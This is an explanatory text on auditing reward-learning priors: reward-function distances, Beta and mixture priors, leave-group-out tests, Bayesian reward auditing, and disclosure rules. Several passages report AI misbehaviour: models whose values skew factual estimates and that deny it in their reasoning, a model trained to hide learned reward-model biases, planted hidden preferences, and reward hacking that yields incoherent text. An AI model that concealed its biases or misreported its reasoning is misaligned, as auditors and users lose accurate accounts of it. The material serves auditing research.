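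Auditing is harder when a model's values affect its answers to questions that don't seem to involve values. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models for estimates in situations where landing on one side of a threshold would lead to a good outcome, and measured how far each model's estimates favoured that side. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, while GPT-5.6 scored 0.16. The models mostly didn't mention this influence in their replies to users, and the Claude models often denied it in their written reasoning. An auditor who only asked these models whether the threshold mattered would have got the wrong answer.

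### Swapping the prior and keeping the feedback

The most direct way to find out how much a prior matters is to retrain the learner on the same feedback with a different prior and compare the results. This is called sensitivity analysis. Christian and colleagues used it when they trained reward models from two base models on the same comparisons.

Comparing behaviour can miss differences between a user's values and the values a learner has inferred. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who ranks three outcomes A, B, C and a learner that has inferred the ranking A, C, B. The learner goes to A while A is available, but otherwise it goes to C, the outcome the user likes least.

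Comparing reward functions by their numerical values doesn't work. Multiplying a reward function by a positive constant changes its values but not how it ranks policies, and two functions with nearly equal values can rank policies in opposite orders.

Gleave and colleagues therefore proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first removes potential shaping, by replacing the reward for each step with

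C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where the capital letters S, A and S′ stand for states and actions drawn at random. If a designer adds a bonus based on some potential Φ, the bonus raises some of these terms and lowers others by the same amount, so it cancels. The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of situations and converts it into a distance:

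√((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for a perfect positive correlation and 1 for a perfect negative one, and rescaling either reward doesn't change it. For a reward model that scores single replies, shaping can only add a constant to the scores of all replies to the same prompt. The auditor can remove it by subtracting each prompt's average score.

An auditor can detect that two priors weight breakages differently only if the sample used to compare them includes breakages. Suppose two robots learn from the same three tidy-ups in rooms with nothing fragile. One robot's prior has a mean weight on breakages of 0 and the other's has a mean of −50, and the feedback leaves both means unchanged. Assume that each tidy-up is a single choice and that tidy-up times have a standard deviation of five seconds, whether or not anything breaks. The distance between the two reward functions is then 0 if nothing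 breaks in the sample, 0.38 if something breaks in 1% of it, and 0.58 if something breaks in 10%.

The result also depends on whether the auditor counts an action's possible outcomes separately. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proposes distances that also ignore how a reward is split between those outcomes, as long as the average stays the same. These distances give both an upper and a lower limit on the largest loss from optimising one reward function instead of the other. EPIC gives neither under *STARC*'s definition of loss, although Gleave and colleagues prove an upper limit for optimal policies.

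STARC's drawback for an audit is that the auditor must know how the environment works, and the distance can change with the environment. The two reward functions from the slippery floor example would have a STARC distance of 0 on that floor but not on a firm one, whereas EPIC would show a difference on both. An auditor who doesn't know where the robot will work should use EPIC or calculate STARC for several environments.

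Both distances ignore the scale of the reward, which matters in reinforcement learning from human feedback. If the penalty for moving away from the starting model stays the same, multiplying the reward by ten moves the assistant much further from that model but leaves both distances unchanged. The auditor should also list the contested questions on which swapping the prior reversed the answer, because a single distance averages over them.

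If nobody knows the true reward function, Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping reward models that are close together. They argue that a large group is more likely to be right because several methods arrived at a similar result. That argument is weak if the reward models share a base model, since the agreement may come from their shared prior.

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) gives a formula for the related case in which a system learns from one judge and an auditor measures its progress with another. On average, the audit overstates the improvement by

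λ × (final bias − initial bias)

where the bias is how much the first judge overrates the system, and λ measures how far the auditor's judge shares that bias. If training to please a judge that favours family has raised this bias by ten points and λ is 0.5, the audit reports five points of improvement that didn't happen. Using a judge from a different model family doesn't guarantee a low λ, because both families may have the same bias.

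### Counting the answers that would reverse a verdict

A user will usually want to know how often they would have to contradict the prior before the learner believed them. Take the child's tower. Let p be the chance that an owner wants the robot to clear unfinished things off the floor, and suppose that earlier homes have given the robot a Beta(8, 2) prior. It starts by expecting 80% of an owner's answers to be "clear it". After k answers of "leave it", the expected share is

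8 / (10 + k)

This is exactly one half after six contrary answers, and it falls below one half at the seventh.

Now suppose that an owner gives five answers, all of them "leave it". The expected share is 8/15, or 53%, so the robot still predicts that the owner wants the tower cleared away. With a uniform prior, the same five answers would have brought the share down to 14%, and the robot would have predicted the opposite.

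The designer could have used a mixture prior to allow for the possibility that the earlier homes were a poor guide. The FDA's draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), describes this method. A mixture prior combines a prior based on earlier data with an uninformative one, using weights that reflect how likely the earlier data are to apply. The table adds a mixture with 90% of its weight on Beta(8, 2) and 10% on the uniform prior.

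| Answers of "leave it" | Beta(8, 2) | Mixture | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 77% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 49.8% | 25% |
| 5 | 53% | 20% | 14% |
| 7 | 47% | 13% | 11% |

The mixture starts out almost as confident as Beta(8, 2), but two contrary answers are enough to reverse it, because they also count as evidence that the earlier homes don't apply to this owner.

The guidance also recommends measuring a prior's effective sample size, which for a Beta prior is the sum of its pseudo-counts. After five real answers, a Beta(8, 2) prior still makes up two thirds of the information. Reversing the prediction of a Beta(80, 20) prior would take 61 contrary answers, so an audit should report the effective sample size along with the starting prediction.

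A robot can also check whether the prior fits a particular owner. Five "leave it" answers in a row have a probability of only 0.3% under Beta(8, 2), compared with 17% under the uniform prior. After those five answers, the robot could suspect that its prior is wrong for this owner and ask before touching the tower. Its prediction would change only after two more "leave it" answers.

The number of answers needed depends on the probability at which the robot's decision changes. If the two possible mistakes are equally bad, that threshold is 50%. If taking apart a tower the owner wanted is four times as bad as leaving one they didn't want, the robot should clear the tower only when the chance that the owner doesn't want it is above 80%. The prior is then exactly at the threshold, so a single contrary answer is enough to decide that the robot should leave the tower.

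These counts all assume that the answers are about towers, so the auditor should also estimate how often ordinary feedback would be about them. No formula gives the count for a reward model, so the auditor has to write contrary comparisons, add them to the feedback a few at a time, and retrain the model after each addition until the verdict changes.

### Leaving out groups and tasks

If a value lies outside the hypothesis space, reward learning can't recover it from any number of answers. To find such gaps, the auditor can leave a group of people out when training the prior, then test it on them as if they were new users. If the prior is learned from a family of tasks, the auditor can leave out one kind of task instead, such as tasks with two goals.

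How accuracy changes as the left-out users give more answers helps show what is wrong with the prior. Suppose the model predicts 60% of their choices after five answers each. If accuracy climbs to 79% after 500, the prior was wrong about these users but could represent what they want. If it stalls at 65%, the model is probably missing something that matters to them.

To interpret the second number, the auditor needs to know how predictable the users are. One way to estimate this is to ask some questions twice. If people give their preferred answer 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, they will agree with themselves on 68% of repeated questions, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. An auditor who observes 68% agreement can infer that no model could predict more than about 80% of the choices. A model that stops improving at 65% accuracy is well below that limit.

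The test needs real people whose values differ from those of the rest, not new users drawn at random from the same pool. Even a deliberately chosen group will reveal only the values that its members have and the others lack. If nobody in any group cares about candour, the model will pass every version of the test but still fail users who do.

If a reward model is built on a language model, an auditor can leave a group out of the comparisons but not out of the pretraining text. The reward model may then do well for that group because the pretraining text included a lot about people like them. A good result is still welcome if the aim is to serve that group, but it is weaker evidence of how the model will do for groups that have written little.

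### Measuring what feedback leaves open

After the learner has received feedback, an auditor can measure its remaining uncertainty. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) built a three-stage procedure for this in *The Alignment Auditor*. In their main test, they trained small language models to produce less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to recover that reward from pairs of texts that continued the same prompt, one from the trained model and one from the original.

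The first stage is Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. It models the reward as a weighted sum of features taken from a language model's internal activity. It then uses the Bradley–Terry model, with the trained model's text as the preferred one in each pair, to infer a Gaussian distribution over the weights instead of a single estimate.

In the second stage, the auditor splits the pairs into five rounds and uses the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. The logarithm of the determinant of the posterior's covariance matrix measures the volume of reward functions that remain plausible, and it should fall from round to round. The auditor also checks whether the learner is more uncertain about unfamiliar text. When Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts, ranking texts by uncertainty about the reward placed an affected text above an unaffected one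 86% to 88% of the time. Ranking them by the toxicity classifier's own score did so only 55% to 58% of the time, where chance is 50%.

The third stage trains the original model on the recovered reward and compares the result with training on the true reward. With the reward recovered after only one round, the model avoided toxic words by producing incoherent fragments such as "Edit. And". With the rewards from later rounds, it wrote coherent text, and toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward. A reward function that predicts choices reasonably well can therefore still be unsafe to optimise, and the first two stages alone might not have revealed this.

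Bou and colleagues report that the volume measure fell from −196 with single-round inference to −897 with five rounds, while accuracy stayed at about 75%. But exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the same evidence arrives in one batch or five, so any extra shrinkage that comes purely from splitting the data is a product of the approximation and doesn't mean that the evidence has ruled out more reward functions.

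The total can also fall while the important question remains unanswered. Suppose a reward has 100 weights, and feedback reduces the variance of 99 of them to a tenth of what it was. The measure drops by 228, but if the remaining weight is the one on breakages, the robot has learned nothing about vases. An auditor should report the remaining uncertainty for each contested question separately.

This audit also has its own prior. It starts with a Gaussian centred on zero for every weight, which Bou and colleagues describe as a belief that no feature matters more than any other. As with the vase, this treats people as equally likely to want more or less of everything. The features come from a language model, and the audit can't detect a concern that they don't capture. Bou and colleagues acknowledge the limits of a weighted sum over fixed features and suggest trying a sparsity prior, which would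 make different assumptions.

### When a correction moves the bias

Correcting an unwanted bias found in an audit can create a different one, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained a small Llama model with a reward model and added a penalty for long replies. The replies became shorter, as intended, but also more confident, and the model answered fewer trivia questions correctly. When they trained without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels.

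Their explanation is that features such as length and confidence are correlated with quality and with each other. When training can no longer raise the score by making replies longer, it makes them sound more certain instead. By the same reasoning, removing a lean towards family could strengthen another lean that tends to appear in the same replies.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of replies can't show whether the correction worked. A successful correction, one that moves the bias elsewhere, and one that does more harm than good can all produce the same scores on that set, even if the auditor knows the true reward of every reply. The three cases differ on replies unlike those in the set, which the assistant learns to write during later training.

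They propose testing the corrected reward model on the replies it leads to. Starting from at least two different models, the auditor either trains an assistant with the reward model or generates many replies and keeps the highest-scoring ones. The auditor then reports how several features changed, including some that the correction didn't target. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none reported enough evidence to show that the bias was gone.

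### Rules on disclosure

The closest official model for disclosing a prior comes from drug trials. Under draft, nonbinding FDA guidance, companies should describe the prior and its assumptions in full, explain why the assumptions are plausible, and list the data behind the prior. Companies that borrow from earlier studies should also describe every source they considered and explain why they left any out. They should measure the prior's influence, repeat the analysis with other reasonable priors, and explain how they will handle data that conflict with the prior. The guidance applies only to medicines, but a developer of reward models could follow nearly all of it.

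The European Union's AI Act is closer to the subject but requires less detail. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists what providers of high-risk AI systems must document. This includes what the system is designed to optimise for, how they used any pretrained systems, the assumptions behind their main design choices, including those about the people the system is for, and the system's accuracy for specific groups. A careful provider could record the choice between Llama and Gemma under these headings, along with the results of leaving groups out. But the annex doesn't mention priors or require providers to report what would have happened under a different one.

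Developers of general-purpose models have a similar duty. According to *AI Act Documents*, an online copy of the law, they must record their key design choices, "including the rationale and assumptions made". Their obligations began to apply on 2 August 2025, and they must give the documents to the EU's AI Office on request, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. This helps regulators, but it doesn't let users find out how many times they would have to say "leave it".

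### Questions that are not on the list

An audit that starts from a list of questions will miss whatever the list's writers didn't think of. A designer who forgot the cat when choosing features may forget it again when writing the questions. Recruiting people with different lives to write the list should help, as should searching for omissions without a list.

*Diff Mining* (2026) describes one such search, which looks for the tokens whose scores fine-tuning has changed. The researchers tried it on a model that had learned 52 invented biases about what reward models prefer and had then learned to hide them. The tokens that stood out included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language, and each pointed to one of the biases. The researchers didn't have to guess these topics in advance. But the search compares a model with its own starting point, so it can't reveal a bias that the starting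 point already had. Finding inherited values would require a comparison with a different base model.

Open-ended searches also raise false alarms. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), an automated auditor questioned models in which the researchers had planted a hidden preference. In about a quarter of the sessions, it reported a bias in favour of nuclear energy, which nobody had planted. The researchers therefore judge detection by how often independent sessions find the same preference. For an audit of a prior, however, the nuclear result might deserve a second look, because nobody plants the values that a model inherits from its training text either. Repeating the sessions can't show whether such a bias comes from the model or from the auditor's own habits.

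Finding that a prior leans one way doesn't settle whether the lean is wrong. Suppose a survey confirms that 80% of owners want unfinished things cleared away. The Beta(8, 2) prior then has the right average, but the robot still clears the floor for an owner who has said "leave it" five times. An audit can't measure whether the robot was entitled to do that.
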